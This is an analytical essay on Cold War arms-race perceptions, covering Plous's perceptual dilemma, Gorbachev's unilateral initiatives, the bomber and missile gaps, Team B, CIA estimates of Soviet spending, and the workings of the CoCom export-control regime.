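
For the 1993 article, Plous asked members of the Australian Parliament and the Israeli Knesset to estimate what Soviet and American leaders preferred. He interpreted the results as support for the perceptual dilemma, though he accepted that the superpowers' preferences had resembled a prisoner's dilemma for much of the Cold War. Foreign politicians have less reason than senators to flatter either superpower, but they have little inside knowledge of either.

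Another Australian survey, designed to check the 1985 findings, covered federal parliamentarians, the Chamber of Commerce, the army and peace groups. Contrary to those findings, respondents more often saw the superpowers as caught in a prisoner's dilemma than in a perceptual one, although the groups differed. Many thought that both countries were aggressive and that a nuclear war was not unlikely. This does not refute Plous, because outsiders can share the misperception he described. But if outsiders' opinions vary this much depending on whom a researcher asks, they are weak evidence for or against his view.

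The senators may not have reported their own preferences accurately. Few politicians would write on a questionnaire that they hoped to arm while the other side disarmed. Even sincere answers can mislead. In a talk on what he calls the prominence effect, the psychologist Paul Slovic (2023) argued that people making a real decision give most weight to whatever they can best defend afterwards. For governments that is national security, and humanitarian values that people hold strongly in the abstract can lose their influence when they conflict with it. A senator might honestly rank mutual reductions first and still vote for a new missile.

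The vote alone would prove nothing, since we would expect the same vote in a perceptual dilemma. A better test is what a state does when it has a chance to arm alone. The Soviet Union expanded its secret biological weapons programme after the 1972 ban, which suggests that it preferred arming alone to any other outcome. Yet Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too, until he toured their old sites in December 1991.

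When the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States had a chance to gain a nuclear advantage, because Russia was in no state to compete. Instead, it cut its stockpile from about 19,000 warheads in 1991 to about 11,000 in 1994. This fits the senators' stated ranking better than it fits a prisoner's dilemma. The evidence is not decisive, though, because few American officials still saw Moscow as an enemy by then, so extra warheads would have had little value to them.

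### Taking the first step

If each side arms only because it misjudges the other, one of them could try to correct the mistake by reducing its arms first. A second article with the main title *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (Plous, 1987) tested this in the laboratory. Participants played either a prisoner's dilemma or a perceptual dilemma, against an opponent who either matched their moves from the start or co-operated unconditionally for a while before matching them.

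When the opponent matched their moves from the start, people stayed competitive in both games, in their feelings and attitudes as well as their moves. An opponent who began with unconditional co-operation drew significantly more co-operation in the perceptual dilemma than in the prisoner's dilemma, as the payoffs predict. A player who likes mutual reductions best will co-operate after learning that the other side is willing, whereas a player in a prisoner's dilemma can gain by exploiting that willingness. However, laboratory participants knew they could not lose their country by making a mistake, and governments may need far more persuading.

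Osgood had earlier proposed a similar remedy, a series of small, announced concessions that he called graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT, and described as an arms race in reverse. The steps would vary in place and in kind, from cultural and scientific exchanges to disarmament, and the rival should not be able to predict the next one before it was announced. The side making the concessions would continue for a time even if the rival did not respond. Plous's version was a clear, time-limited series of disarmament initiatives.

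A time limit on an initiative caps the loss if the rival does nothing and makes it easier for a leader to win support at home. But it also makes the initiative weaker evidence of peaceful intent, because the state gives up less. An initiative has to require a state to give up enough that a hostile state would not take it, but not so much that a peaceful state would be in danger if the rival did not respond.

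### Gorbachev's initiatives and the American response

Gorbachev tried something close to Plous's remedy within months of taking office. On 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, the Soviet Union began a pause in nuclear testing that was to last until the end of the year, and invited the United States to join. Gorbachev extended the pause several times. The Reagan administration said that Soviet scientists had just finished a busy series of tests, and kept testing. The Soviet Union resumed in February 1987.

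The moratorium's failure is evidence against Osgood's plan, but the moratorium was an imperfect test of it. Some scholars thought that Gorbachev had attached more conditions than the plan allowed. The Soviet Union also gave up little if the Americans were right about the tests that came before the moratorium, and Soviet scientists could start testing again whenever they liked, as they eventually did.

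In *Personality, Unilateralism, or Bullying*, Schneider, Widmer and Ruloff looked for the effect of unilateral initiatives in 504 months of data, from 1948 to 1989. They scored each month by adding up friendly Soviet acts towards the United States and subtracting hostile ones, with each act weighted by importance. Soviet behaviour improved abruptly when Gorbachev took over in March 1985 and stayed better. No other change of Soviet leader had this effect. When American behaviour was neutral, the typical monthly score rose from about −18 to about +17. The researchers detected no additional improvement in the months of Gorbachev's unilateral initiatives.

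This was a strange way to test GRIT, however, because they measured Soviet behaviour. Osgood claimed that one side's concessions would change the other side's behaviour, so they should have looked for an effect in Washington.

For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo read more than 30,000 archival papers and intelligence reports to find out what leaders and intelligence agencies treated as evidence of a rival's intentions. Many theorists expect them to watch either the rival's military strength or its actions that require sacrifice, such as leaving a war. Yarhi-Milo found that people disagreed about which actions counted as evidence, and that leaders gave great weight to what they had seen for themselves.

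In December 1985 Reagan still thought Gorbachev was committed to the old Soviet goals. His view began to shift in 1987, when Gorbachev accepted the American terms on medium-range missiles, under which the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. In the spring of 1988 Soviet troops began to leave Afghanistan, and Gorbachev proposed competitive elections, secret ballots and independent courts. These steps persuaded Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, that Soviet aims had changed. In Moscow soon afterwards, Reagan said his phrase "evil empire" belonged to "another time, another era".

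Some of what persuaded Reagan was easy for Gorbachev to do. Reagan had given him lists of people who wanted to leave the Soviet Union, and some of them began to receive exit permits. The usual theory of signals implies that Reagan should have ignored such an easy step, but he had asked for it personally and saw it as real action. He also came to like Gorbachev over four summits and said openly that this was one reason he trusted him.

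Caspar Weinberger, defence secretary until late 1987, saw the same events but did not change his opinion. He wrote in 1990 that neither the missile treaty, which Gorbachev had signed on Reagan's terms, nor the withdrawal from Afghanistan meant that Moscow had given up its aggressive designs. In 2002 he was still calling Gorbachev a committed communist. Yarhi-Milo offers several possible reasons, including that Weinberger had spent less time with Soviet leaders than Reagan and Shultz had.

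American intelligence agencies judged Soviet intentions mainly by Soviet weapons, which they knew how to count but tended to overestimate. Throughout 1987 and 1988, they jointly assessed Gorbachev's foreign policy as tactical, a pause to rebuild the economy and weaken support for Western rearmament. They did not revise this view until mid-1989. Gorbachev told the United Nations in December 1988 that he would cut his armed forces by 500,000 men, including 50,000 stationed in Eastern Europe, but the agencies did not change their estimates of the military balance until he had begun to carry out the cuts in late 1989. Five days after the Berlin Wall opened, they still warned of a possible unprovoked attack on Western Europe.

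The agencies' reading was reasonable in 1985. A few months before taking office, Gorbachev had said that only faster growth would let the country enter the new millennium as a great power, so an analyst could fairly suspect that he wanted a pause in the arms race before resuming it. By the end of 1988 this suspicion was harder to defend, because the Soviet Union was giving up forward military positions, which a country planning a new buildup would not usually do.

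Reagan's method of trusting his impressions was not obviously better than the analysts'. Neville Chamberlain did the same, and after meeting Hitler in September 1938 he wrote to his sister that Hitler was "a man who could be relied upon". Reagan, unlike Chamberlain, also had other evidence. Inspectors could watch the missiles being cut up, and Soviet soldiers were going home.

Personal feeling could also harden an enemy image. Jimmy Carter believed he and Brezhnev had reached a real understanding in Vienna in June 1979. When Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan six months later, Carter felt personally deceived and decided that the Soviet Union was expansionist. His secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, thought the invasion was an aberration with a mainly defensive motive. His national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, had been sure of a Soviet grand design since the beginning of the year.

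*Images and Arms Control* (1991), by Keith Shimko, examines whether such differences governed policy. Shimko coded the statements of Reagan, Shultz, Weinberger and two officials who worked on arms control, Richard Perle at the Pentagon and Richard Burt at the State Department, for what each believed about Soviet power, motives, attitudes towards the United States and decision-making. He compared these beliefs with each man's positions on the unratified SALT II treaty, medium-range missiles, long-range missiles and missile defence, and found that they corresponded.

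With only five men, it is hard to tell whether their positions came from their image of the Soviet Union or from their jobs. Weinberger and Perle worked for the Defense Department, which would lose weapons under a treaty, while Shultz and Burt worked for the State Department, which would negotiate it. But presidents may also appoint people to such posts because of their opinions, in which case the image came first. Shimko thought that Weinberger's view of the Soviet Union was about as hard-line as a view could be, whereas Reagan's understanding was rather superficial and his beliefs may not have formed a coherent image. Reagan may therefore have had less of a theory to give up, even though he called the Soviet Union evil more memorably than anyone else in his administration.

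### Soviet weakness as the rival explanation

All this might matter little if the Soviet Union stopped competing because it could no longer afford to. *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (Brooks and Wohlforth, 2000) makes the best case for that view. Soviet growth had been slowing since 1960, and it fell by half between 1975 and 1980. In the ten years before Gorbachev took office, the American economy grew about one percentage point a year faster than the Soviet one. Before the First World War, Britain had lagged Germany by only 0.8 points a year, which was enough to alarm the British and change their foreign policy. The Soviet economy was also smaller, never exceeding 57 per cent of the American one even on a CIA estimate that most economists think too generous.

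Brooks and Wohlforth argue that much of the "new thinking" in Moscow was itself a response to these pressures, though they do not deny that ideas matter.

Their argument looks even stronger in the payoff tables. Suppose that in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, A loses 1.5 points whenever it arms, because its economy can no longer carry the burden. If B reduces, A now gets 2.5 by arming and 3 by reducing. If B arms, A gets 0.5 by arming and 1 by reducing. A will therefore reduce whatever B does, even if it doesn't trust B. Gorbachev's troop cuts of December 1988 seem to fit this case, since he asked for nothing in return. Soviet nuclear weapons made the choice easier, because he could bring troops home without inviting an invasion.

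The timing is a problem for the economic explanation. Soviet growth had been poor for a decade, during which Brezhnev deployed new missiles and invaded Afghanistan, and Yuri Andropov's negotiators walked out of the missile talks. Brooks and Wohlforth can answer that a slump looks temporary at first, and that this one was not plainly permanent until the early 1980s. But the abrupt change that Schneider and colleagues found in March 1985 suggests that it mattered who was in charge. Lebow (1999), in *The rise and fall of the Cold War in comparative perspective*, likewise describes a consensus among Western and Russian scholars that Gorbachev's policies were the immediate cause of the change.

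Brooks and Wohlforth also look at the Soviet hard-liners, who felt the economic pressure but disliked the new ideas. If the hard-liners also accepted retreat, economic pressure explains it better than the new ideas do. The career of Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, only partly supports this argument. He helped negotiate the treaty on medium-range missiles, then left his post as Gorbachev announced the unilateral cuts. Economic pressure may have pushed almost any Soviet leader towards arms control without determining how far he would go or how much he would ask for in exchange.

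American pressure is a related explanation, since Reagan's military build-up made it more expensive for the Soviet Union to compete. Schneider and colleagues concluded that this pressure mattered less than Gorbachev's arrival. They found that American policy had turned hostile under Carter and did not change measurably when Reagan took office, though Soviet behaviour followed American moves more closely during Reagan's presidency than before.

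Economic weakness explains what happened in Washington much less well. Reagan and Shultz did not decide that the Soviet Union was too poor to be dangerous. The Pentagon was telling them that Soviet military power was still growing, but their view of Soviet intentions changed anyway, largely because of what Gorbachev did in Afghanistan and at home. Forsberg's *Power, interests and trust* (1999) accordingly describes the end of the Cold War as a process of growing trust. *Security dilemmas and the end of the Cold War* (1999) credits GRIT with a role in ending the military conflict but objects that the Cold War was never only about the military balance. Reagan's interest in elections and exit permits supports this objection.

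A defensible version of Weinberger's suspicion is that concessions made out of weakness may not outlast the weakness. Russia cut its forces in the 1990s when it was poor, rearmed when oil made it richer, and invaded Ukraine in 2014 and again in 2022. This history gives some support for judging a rival by what it will be able to do later. But Weinberger based his argument on Gorbachev's communism, and the government that rearmed was not communist.

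## Estimates of Soviet strength and American military spending

Ostrom and Marra found that the US military budget followed American estimates of Soviet spending. For much of the Cold War, estimates of Soviet strength were poor, and the best-known ones were far too high. The people who produced or quoted them often stood to gain from a high figure, though that alone does not show that anyone made up the danger.

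### Inflation, error and caution

Threat inflation means presenting a danger as greater than the evidence available at the time supports. If an analyst sees real signs of a large missile programme and forecasts one, but the rival then cancels it, the forecast is an honest error. A later missile count can show that the forecast was wrong, but to judge whether it was inflated, a historian has to look at what the analyst knew at the time. Inflation does not require lying, since people can convince themselves of more than their evidence supports.

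Worst-case planning is different again, because planners can prepare for a danger they think unlikely, as a householder insures against fire. McNamara defended the practice in 1967: "Security depends upon assuming a worst plausible case". It becomes threat inflation when someone presents the worst case as what the rival is actually doing.

Writing in 2004 about the case for invading Iraq, the political scientist Chaim Kaufmann suggested several signs of threat inflation that can be checked without knowing officials' motives. One is a claim outside the range that disinterested experts would find plausible. Another is a run of worst-case judgements on largely unrelated questions, since honest errors should sometimes underestimate the threat. Kaufmann also looked for circular arguments and for double standards, where alarming reports are accepted easily and reassuring ones are questioned closely.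 One can also compare what officials claimed in public with what they wrote in secret, and check whether their figures fell when better evidence came in.

An estimator's interests are a reason to check an estimate more carefully, but they reveal little about whether it is accurate. The US Air Force, which stood to receive more missiles if the Soviets had many, gave high estimates of Soviet missile numbers. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, gave low ones. The low estimates were closer to the truth, but that does not prove that the Army and Navy were less influenced by their own interests.

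### The bomber gap

The first famous overestimate was of Soviet bombers. At an air show near Moscow in July 1955, Soviet pilots apparently flew the same few Bison bombers past the crowd more than once, and American attachés counted about 28, though the Bison was barely in production. Such sightings, the size of Soviet factories, and the mirror-imaging described earlier led to forecasts of a huge bomber fleet. In 1956 Senator Stuart Symington, a former secretary of the Air Force, held hearings on the threat, and Congress gave the Air Force roughly $900 million more than President Eisenhower had requested.

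That July the CIA began flying the U-2, a spy plane that flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach. Photographs from its first flights showed no Bisons at any of nine long-range bomber bases in the western Soviet Union. Analysts cut their forecasts, but Eisenhower could not publish the photographs without admitting to the flights, so the public argument continued without the best evidence.

### How analysts forecast hundreds of missiles

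In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a warhead to another continent, and in October it launched Sputnik. The CIA paper *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* records that American intelligence agencies had expected the first few Soviet ICBMs to be ready for use in 1960 or 1961, but moved the date forward to between mid-1958 and mid-1959. In December, in the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), the agencies judged that the Soviet Union could have its first 10 ICBMs in that period, 100 about a year later, and 500 two or at most three years after the first 10. They thought the programme had an extremely high priority and might already be a "crash" effort.

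Forecasts of Soviet missile strength in the late 1950s estimated how many missiles the Soviet Union *could* build. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* traces much of the later confusion to comparisons between this maximum and the number that the United States actually planned to build. In 1959 the defence secretary, Neil McElroy, testified that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the Americans. His successor, Thomas Gates, told Congress in January 1960 that the estimates now dealt with what the Soviet Union probably would do, and that there was no gap.

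Senator Lyndon Johnson, who was chairing hearings on the subject, wanted to know why the administration had changed its measure. The change looked like a trick to make the problem disappear. But the analysts also had new evidence, described in *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history (Parkinson and Potter, 2011). A panel of outside missile experts had expected the Soviet Union to carry out 20 to 30 more test flights between November 1958 and July 1959. By late August there had been 15. The panel concluded that the programme was "deliberate" and not a crash effort.

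The next major estimate, which the agencies approved in February 1960, forecast 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961 and 350 to 450 by mid-1963. Analysts had begun to count launchers because a missile without one is not ready to fire. The Air Force agreed with the other agencies on the 1961 forecast but predicted 640 launchers by mid-1963 and 880 by mid-1964.

The Air Force's intelligence chief, Major General James Walsh, had seen the same photographs and test data as everyone else. The reasons for his estimate, printed in the State Department's documentary series under the title *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1960), were mostly about Soviet aims. Walsh thought Soviet leaders would not be content with a force that deterred attack. He believed they wanted "decisive military superiority" whatever the cost, and so must be building the force it required. He based his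 estimate on an image of the enemy, with very little evidence about missiles.

In the spring of 1960 an American working group checked about 95 places where the Soviet Union might be deploying ICBMs. It confirmed only one, the test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan. CIA analysts asked American contractors what a force of 500 missiles would involve and estimated that the Soviet Union would need up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories. They found no sign of such an effort. The Air Force answered that U-2 pilots had not photographed most of the country, so the missiles could be in the areas they had missed.

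The failure to find launch sites in the photographs was good evidence against a large Soviet missile force, even if the photographs covered only a quarter of the likely territory. Suppose the Soviet Union was aiming for 200 launchers by mid-1961, with eight to a site, the arrangement it later used. Each site took around two years to build, so about 25 would have been under construction in early 1960. If the sites lay at random within the likely territory, the chance of missing all 25 would be 0.75 to the 25th power, or less than one in a thousand. The real odds were less extreme, because sites do not lie at random and cameras can miss things. The photographs were almost no evidence against a tiny force, since the chance of missing a single site would be three in four.

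In a dissent to the August 1960 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, the Army's intelligence chief argued that much of the evidence was negative and that setting it aside as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation". The agencies could no longer agree on a single forecast, so they printed three, of 200, 400 and 700 Soviet launchers by mid-1963, and added 36 dissenting footnotes.

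Still, the majority's error was understandable. Soviet engineers kept testing their first ICBM, the SS-6, with good results, and analysts did not know that Soviet leaders had decided to deploy very few. The missile was enormous, and crews could not keep its supercooled fuel on board for long, so the Soviet Union was waiting for a smaller successor.

Khrushchev tried to mislead the Americans about Soviet strength. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had organised the mass production of ICBMs, and a CIA paper that June treated the claim as fact. When his son Sergei once asked why he exaggerated, Khrushchev replied that the number of missiles was not so important so long as the Americans believed in Soviet power.

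### The 1960 election and the four launchers

Senator John F. Kennedy used the missile gap against the Eisenhower administration throughout his presidential campaign. In October 1960 he told a television audience that the Soviet Union would be ahead "in those very decisive weapons of war in the early 1960s". Reeves's *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises* quotes another of his statements, that the country faced "a gap on which we are gambling with our survival".

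Kennedy's missile numbers had a basis in secret intelligence. The February 1960 estimate projected 140 to 200 Soviet ICBM launchers in mid-1961 and 250 to 350 a year later. The United States had about 42 in mid-1961 and planned to have about 126 by mid-1962. Anyone who believed the majority forecast, leaving aside the Air Force's, would have expected a real ICBM gap for a year or two. But Kennedy's talk of gambling with survival was exaggerated. In mid-1961 the United States also had more than 1,700 bombers and 80 missiles on Polaris submarines, and the estimators thought Soviet leaders could not prevent the nuclear devastation of their own country.

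Belief in the missile gap ended quickly once satellite cameras could cover the whole Soviet Union. U-2 flights over the country had stopped after a Soviet missile brought one down on 1 May 1960. That August, a satellite in the secret CORONA programme returned more usable film of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined, according to Bird and Bird in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, reported that the gap was Khrushchev's hoax. Satellite photographs from that summer identified the first operational missile sites and showed that many suspected sites were not missile sites.

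In *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (21 September 1961), US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 launchers able to fire missiles at the United States. The Air Force dissented, estimating about 50, but the true number was four.

| When the forecast was made | Majority, for mid-1961 | Air Force, for mid-1961 | Majority, for mid-1963 | Air Force, for mid-1963 |
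|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | 350–450 | 640 |
| August 1960 (CIA in place of a majority) | between 50 and 200 | about 200 | 400 | 700 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | 150–300 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | about 50 | 75–125 | 250 |
| **Later count** | **4** | **4** | **91** | **91** |

The majority's figures fell as the evidence came in, as honest errors usually do, and by September 1961 its forecast for 1963 was right. The Air Force's figures fell more slowly and stayed well above everyone else's even after the photographs. McNamara, who became defence secretary in 1961, told the Boston broadcaster WGBH in an interview that the Air Force had misread the data and had not meant to mislead anybody. He may well have been right that the Air Force was sincere, but its estimates were still threat inflation by the definition used here, because it relied on its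 view of Soviet aims to fill in what nobody had observed.

### Did the gap claim build the American missiles?

Kennedy greatly expanded American missile programmes in his first months in office. In March 1961, in his *Special Message to the Congress on the Defense Budget*, he asked for 29 Polaris submarines instead of the 19 Eisenhower had planned, and for double the capacity to produce Minuteman, a small solid-fuelled ICBM kept in underground silos. Two supplementary requests that year raised the defence budget by more than 15 per cent, according to the publisher's description of Preble's *John F. Kennedy and the Missile Gap* (2004). The book argues that the administration kept the myth of a missile gap alive to justify the build-up.

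The administration's own papers give other reasons for the missile buildup. A Pentagon budget review from early 1961, reprinted in the State Department's series Foreign Relations of the United States, emphasized that American deterrence rested almost wholly on bombers at about 60 bases. Two-thirds of the bombers were not on alert, and a surprise attack might have destroyed most of the force on the ground. The review's case for missiles that could survive an attack did not depend on the Soviet Union being ahead. Kennedy likewise told Congress that deterrence did not depend on a simple comparison of missiles, though in the same passage he said it was publicly acknowledged that the United States had not led the world in missile strength. Some weeks earlier, McNamara had told reporters that he could find no missile gap, and the headline made Kennedy furious.

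Decisions made after the missile gap vanished are better evidence of the motives for the American build-up than anyone's stated reasons. In the autumn of 1961, McNamara estimated in a *Draft Memorandum* to Kennedy that the Soviets had 25 to 50 launchers. He still recommended increasing American ICBMs and Polaris missiles from 122 in 1961 to 1,887 in 1967. The Air Force and Navy wanted 3,569. If fear of a gap had been the only reason for the build-up, the plan should have shrunk in September 1961.

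A 1963 comment on the Pentagon's plans, published in Foreign Relations of the United States, compares three years of them. The number of Soviet targets that American planners most urgently needed to hit fell from 1,225 to 750, while the planned American missile force stayed at around 2,000. The justification changed each year, from the ability to strike Soviet forces in 1961 to limiting damage to the United States in 1962 and the certainty of destroying Soviet society in 1963. The commenter suspected that the totals were the lowest the armed services would accept. He also saw no point in giving a political issue to supporters of Barry Goldwater, the hawkish Republican senator who ran for president the next year.

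The same comment shows how worst-case planning can go wrong even when no one inflates the estimates. The Pentagon justified 1,200 Minuteman missiles instead of 950 by assuming six unfavourable conditions at once, such as better Soviet defences and less reliable American missiles. Even if each condition was as likely as the expected outcome, the chance of all six together was one in 64, assuming they were unrelated. In that case the extra 250 missiles would have raised the share of the Soviet population killed from 25 to 30 per cent, and under the expected conditions from 68 to 71 per cent.

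The United States ended up with 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 656 launchers on 41 Polaris submarines. The claim of a missile gap explains only part of this force. It probably helped elect a president who had promised more missiles, and made a smaller programme politically awkward. The vulnerability of American bombers and the demands of the armed services account for much of the rest.

### Errors in the other direction

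American analysts also underestimated the Soviet Union, sometimes badly. In July 1948 they estimated that the first Soviet atomic test could come no earlier than mid-1950 and would most probably come in mid-1953. A CIA memorandum dated 20 September 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet test, still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date.

American forecasts of Soviet missile numbers in the mid-1960s were too low. In October 1963, having just learned how few missiles the Soviet Union had built, US intelligence agencies forecast that it would have 400 to 700 ICBM launchers in mid-1969. Their estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963), also said that the Soviet Union did not appear to be trying to match the United States in numbers. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara went further in 1965, telling an interviewer that Soviet leaders had decided they had lost the quantitative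 race. The Soviet Union had about 1,000 launchers in mid-1969. By October 1972 it had 1,527, according to an intelligence estimate posted by The Black Vault, an online archive of declassified documents.

Albert Wohlstetter, a nuclear strategist at the University of Chicago, checked 51 of the forecasts of Soviet forces that defence secretaries gave Congress in the 1960s against later counts. In a 1974 article, *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, he reported that the Soviet force exceeded the middle of the forecast range 49 times and the top 42 times. Wohlstetter concluded that the familiar story, in which American exaggeration drives the arms race, was wrong for that decade.

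Critics answered that he had started counting just after the missile gap, which left out the largest overestimates, and that he had ignored Soviet missile defences, which American officials had also overestimated. Both objections are fair. But nearly all of the 51 forecasts he examined were too low, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the Pentagon always exaggerated. Analysts seem instead to have been correcting for their last mistake. The Air Force officers who had greatly overestimated the Soviet missile force of 1961 could also point out that Soviet leaders eventually built far more than a minimum deterrent.

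### Team B

By the mid-1970s conservatives thought the CIA was still making the mistake Wohlstetter had described. In 1976 the agency's director, George H. W. Bush, agreed to let outside experts write a competing assessment from the same secret material. One panel, under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, dealt with Soviet objectives, and its report is usually what people mean by Team B. Its members included Paul Nitze, who had been warning about Soviet power since 1950.

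Pipes's panel accused the CIA of mirror-imaging. It argued that analysts had counted Soviet weapons carefully but then assumed that Soviet leaders, like Americans, saw nuclear war as unwinnable. The panel thought Soviet leaders were seeking superiority and preparing to fight and win such a war if it came. The criticism had some merit, since Soviet officers did plan in detail to fight with nuclear weapons, and the agencies had been wrong in 1963 about whether Moscow would try to catch up.

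The panel did worse on particular weapons. It suggested that the Soviet Union might have 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was less than half that. Its passage on submarines repeated the Air Force's reasoning of 1960 almost exactly. The panel found no sign that the Soviet Union had deployed a system for detecting submarines by means other than sound. It had trouble understanding this, given how much Soviet scientists had invested in the problem, and raised the possibility that some such systems were already in service. An analyst who reasons this way can treat a lack of evidence as a sign of concealment, and a search that finds nothing will then not reassure them.

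How much influence Team B had is disputed, because the CIA's own estimate that year was already gloomier than earlier ones. In 1989 the CIA reviewed its forecasts and found that every major estimate from 1974 to 1986 had overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its long-range nuclear forces. The errors of the 1960s, by contrast, had been underestimates.

### How much was Moscow spending?

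The Soviet government published a single implausible figure for defence spending each year, so the CIA made its own estimate. Analysts estimated how many tanks, missiles and soldiers the Soviet Union had and multiplied each number by a price. They used dollar prices to compare the total with American spending. They needed rouble prices, which were much harder to find, to judge the burden on the Soviet economy.

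In 1976 the CIA raised its estimate of the Soviet defence burden from about 6 per cent of national output, or 6 to 8 per cent in some versions, to between 11 and 13 per cent. The number of weapons had hardly changed, but new information on Soviet prices had shown that they cost about twice as many roubles as analysts had assumed. If a country with an output of 5,000 million roubles buys 100 missiles at 3 million each, it spends 6 per cent of its output on them. If the same 100 missiles cost 6 million each, it spends 12 per cent. Many people nevertheless took the new estimate to mean that the Soviet Union was twice as strong as they had thought.

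The obvious lesson of the correction was that Soviet arms factories were much less efficient than the CIA had believed, which made the Soviet Union a weaker competitor over the long run. Hawks inferred, not unreasonably, that leaders willing to spend an eighth of their country's output on the military must want military power very much. The correction therefore lowered estimates of Soviet capabilities, at least in the long run, but raised some readers' estimates of Soviet ambitions.

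The economist Franklyn Holzman spent years pointing out a flaw in the dollar comparisons. Analysts valued each Soviet conscript at an American soldier's pay, so when Congress raised American pay, estimated Soviet spending rose too. With about four million men in the Soviet forces and two million in the American, a raise of $1,000 a head added some $4 billion to the Soviet total and $2 billion to the American one. The apparent gap widened by $2 billion without any change in Soviet forces.

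In the early 1980s the CIA found that it had missed a slowdown in Soviet military spending. It had been reporting growth of 4 or 5 per cent a year after inflation, but now told Congress that growth had fallen to about 2 per cent after 1976 and that procurement, the purchase of new weapons, had been almost flat since the mid-1970s. The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, accepted much of this but thought that procurement had begun to rise again by 1983, and faster than the CIA estimated.

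Senior officials went on describing a steady, relentless Soviet build-up, which had been the main argument for American increases under Carter and then Reagan. By 1983 they had evidence from their own government's testimony that the build-up was no longer steady. Anyone who knew of this evidence and kept citing the old growth rate was inflating the threat, even by a strict standard. A more careful official could have defended the policy by citing the level of Soviet procurement, which was still a reason for concern. Although procurement had stopped growing, it gave Soviet forces more than a thousand ICBMs, about 5,000 fighters and some 15,000 tanks between 1977 and 1982.

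### Images, opinion and budgets

Estimates of Soviet strength mattered partly because military budgets responded to what people believed about the Soviet Union. The political scientists Jon Hurwitz and Mark Peffley tested one part of this link, between the public's image of the rival and its views on policy. In *Public Images of the Soviet Union* (1990), they found that Americans who saw the Soviet Union as hostile and untrustworthy were markedly more likely to favour military spending and a hard line abroad. A single survey cannot show that the image came first, since someone who already favours a strong military may adopt a hostile image to match. So they also interviewed the same people twice, in 1987 and 1988, as relations with Gorbachev improved. People whose image of the Soviet Union softened tended to soften on policy too. This is better evidence, though the same news reports could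 have changed both opinions.

In *Public Opinion and the Common Defense* (1992), Thomas Hartley and Bruce Russett compared yearly changes in American poll responses on defence spending with yearly changes in the spending itself from 1965 to 1990. They found that spending followed opinion. Opinion had a smaller effect than Soviet military spending or the gap between Soviet and American spending, but a larger one than the federal deficit or how hostile or co-operative the Soviet Union was towards the United States. They looked for signs that the government had systematically steered public opinion and found none.

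The best dollar estimate of how much public demand raised military spending comes from Larry Bartels's 1991 study of House votes on the first Reagan budgets. Bartels found that members whose constituents wanted more defence spending in 1980 voted for more of it. He estimated that public demand added about $17 billion to the 1982 military budget, or roughly a tenth. The polling came before the votes, so the votes cannot have caused the opinions.

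Over longer periods, military spending also affects public opinion. In 1978 about a quarter of Americans told the General Social Survey, a long-running national poll, that the country spent too little on defence. The share rose to over half in 1980, after the seizure of American hostages in Iran and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, then fell below a fifth by 1984, with the Reagan build-up well under way. Once voters had the increase they wanted, fewer called for more, though the budget kept growing for another year or so.

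Hartley and Russett found that the US military budget responded to Soviet military spending. Nobody in the West knew what the Soviet Union was really spending, so Hartley and Russett had to use American estimates. Their finding, like Ostrom and Marra's, was therefore that the budget responded to what American analysts estimated. Those analysts misjudged the growth rate of Soviet spending for several years after 1976, and in those years Congress was responding partly to their mistake.

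## Denying a rival technology, from Soviet computers to Chinese AI chips

A government that fears a rival's growing strength can build up its own forces, as Congress did partly on the strength of the CIA's mistaken figures. It can also try to keep the rival weak by refusing to sell to it. Export controls are legal limits on selling specified goods or knowledge to a rival state. The argument for them depends on four premises:

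- The rival will put the technology to military use.
- The rival cannot soon make a substitute or buy one elsewhere.
- The rival loses more than one's own firms and alliances do.
- Denial will not provoke an effort that leaves the rival better supplied than before.

An enemy image makes the premise about military use easy to accept, but it has little bearing on whether the rival can find a substitute. The Soviet Union could have been as hostile as Dulles thought and still have bought its machine tools in Japan. An official who is 80 per cent sure of each of the four premises, and whose doubts about them are unrelated, should be only about 41 per cent sure that they are all true.

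### How CoCom worked

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, known as CoCom, to agree on what they would not sell to communist states. It met in Paris and was not based on a treaty. According to *Balancing the National Interest*, a 1987 study by a National Academies expert panel, its members by then were Japan and every NATO country except Iceland, and they kept three lists, covering munitions, nuclear energy, and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Members had little interest in selling Moscow tanks or reactors for making plutonium, so most disputes were about dual-use goods such as computers and machine tools.

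CoCom decided by consensus and had no inspectors. Each government wrote the lists into its own law and enforced them with its own customs officers. A firm that wanted to sell a listed item could ask its government to seek an exception, which any other member could block. In the 1970s the United States asked for more exceptions than any other member. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, it stopped agreeing to exceptions for the Soviet Union.

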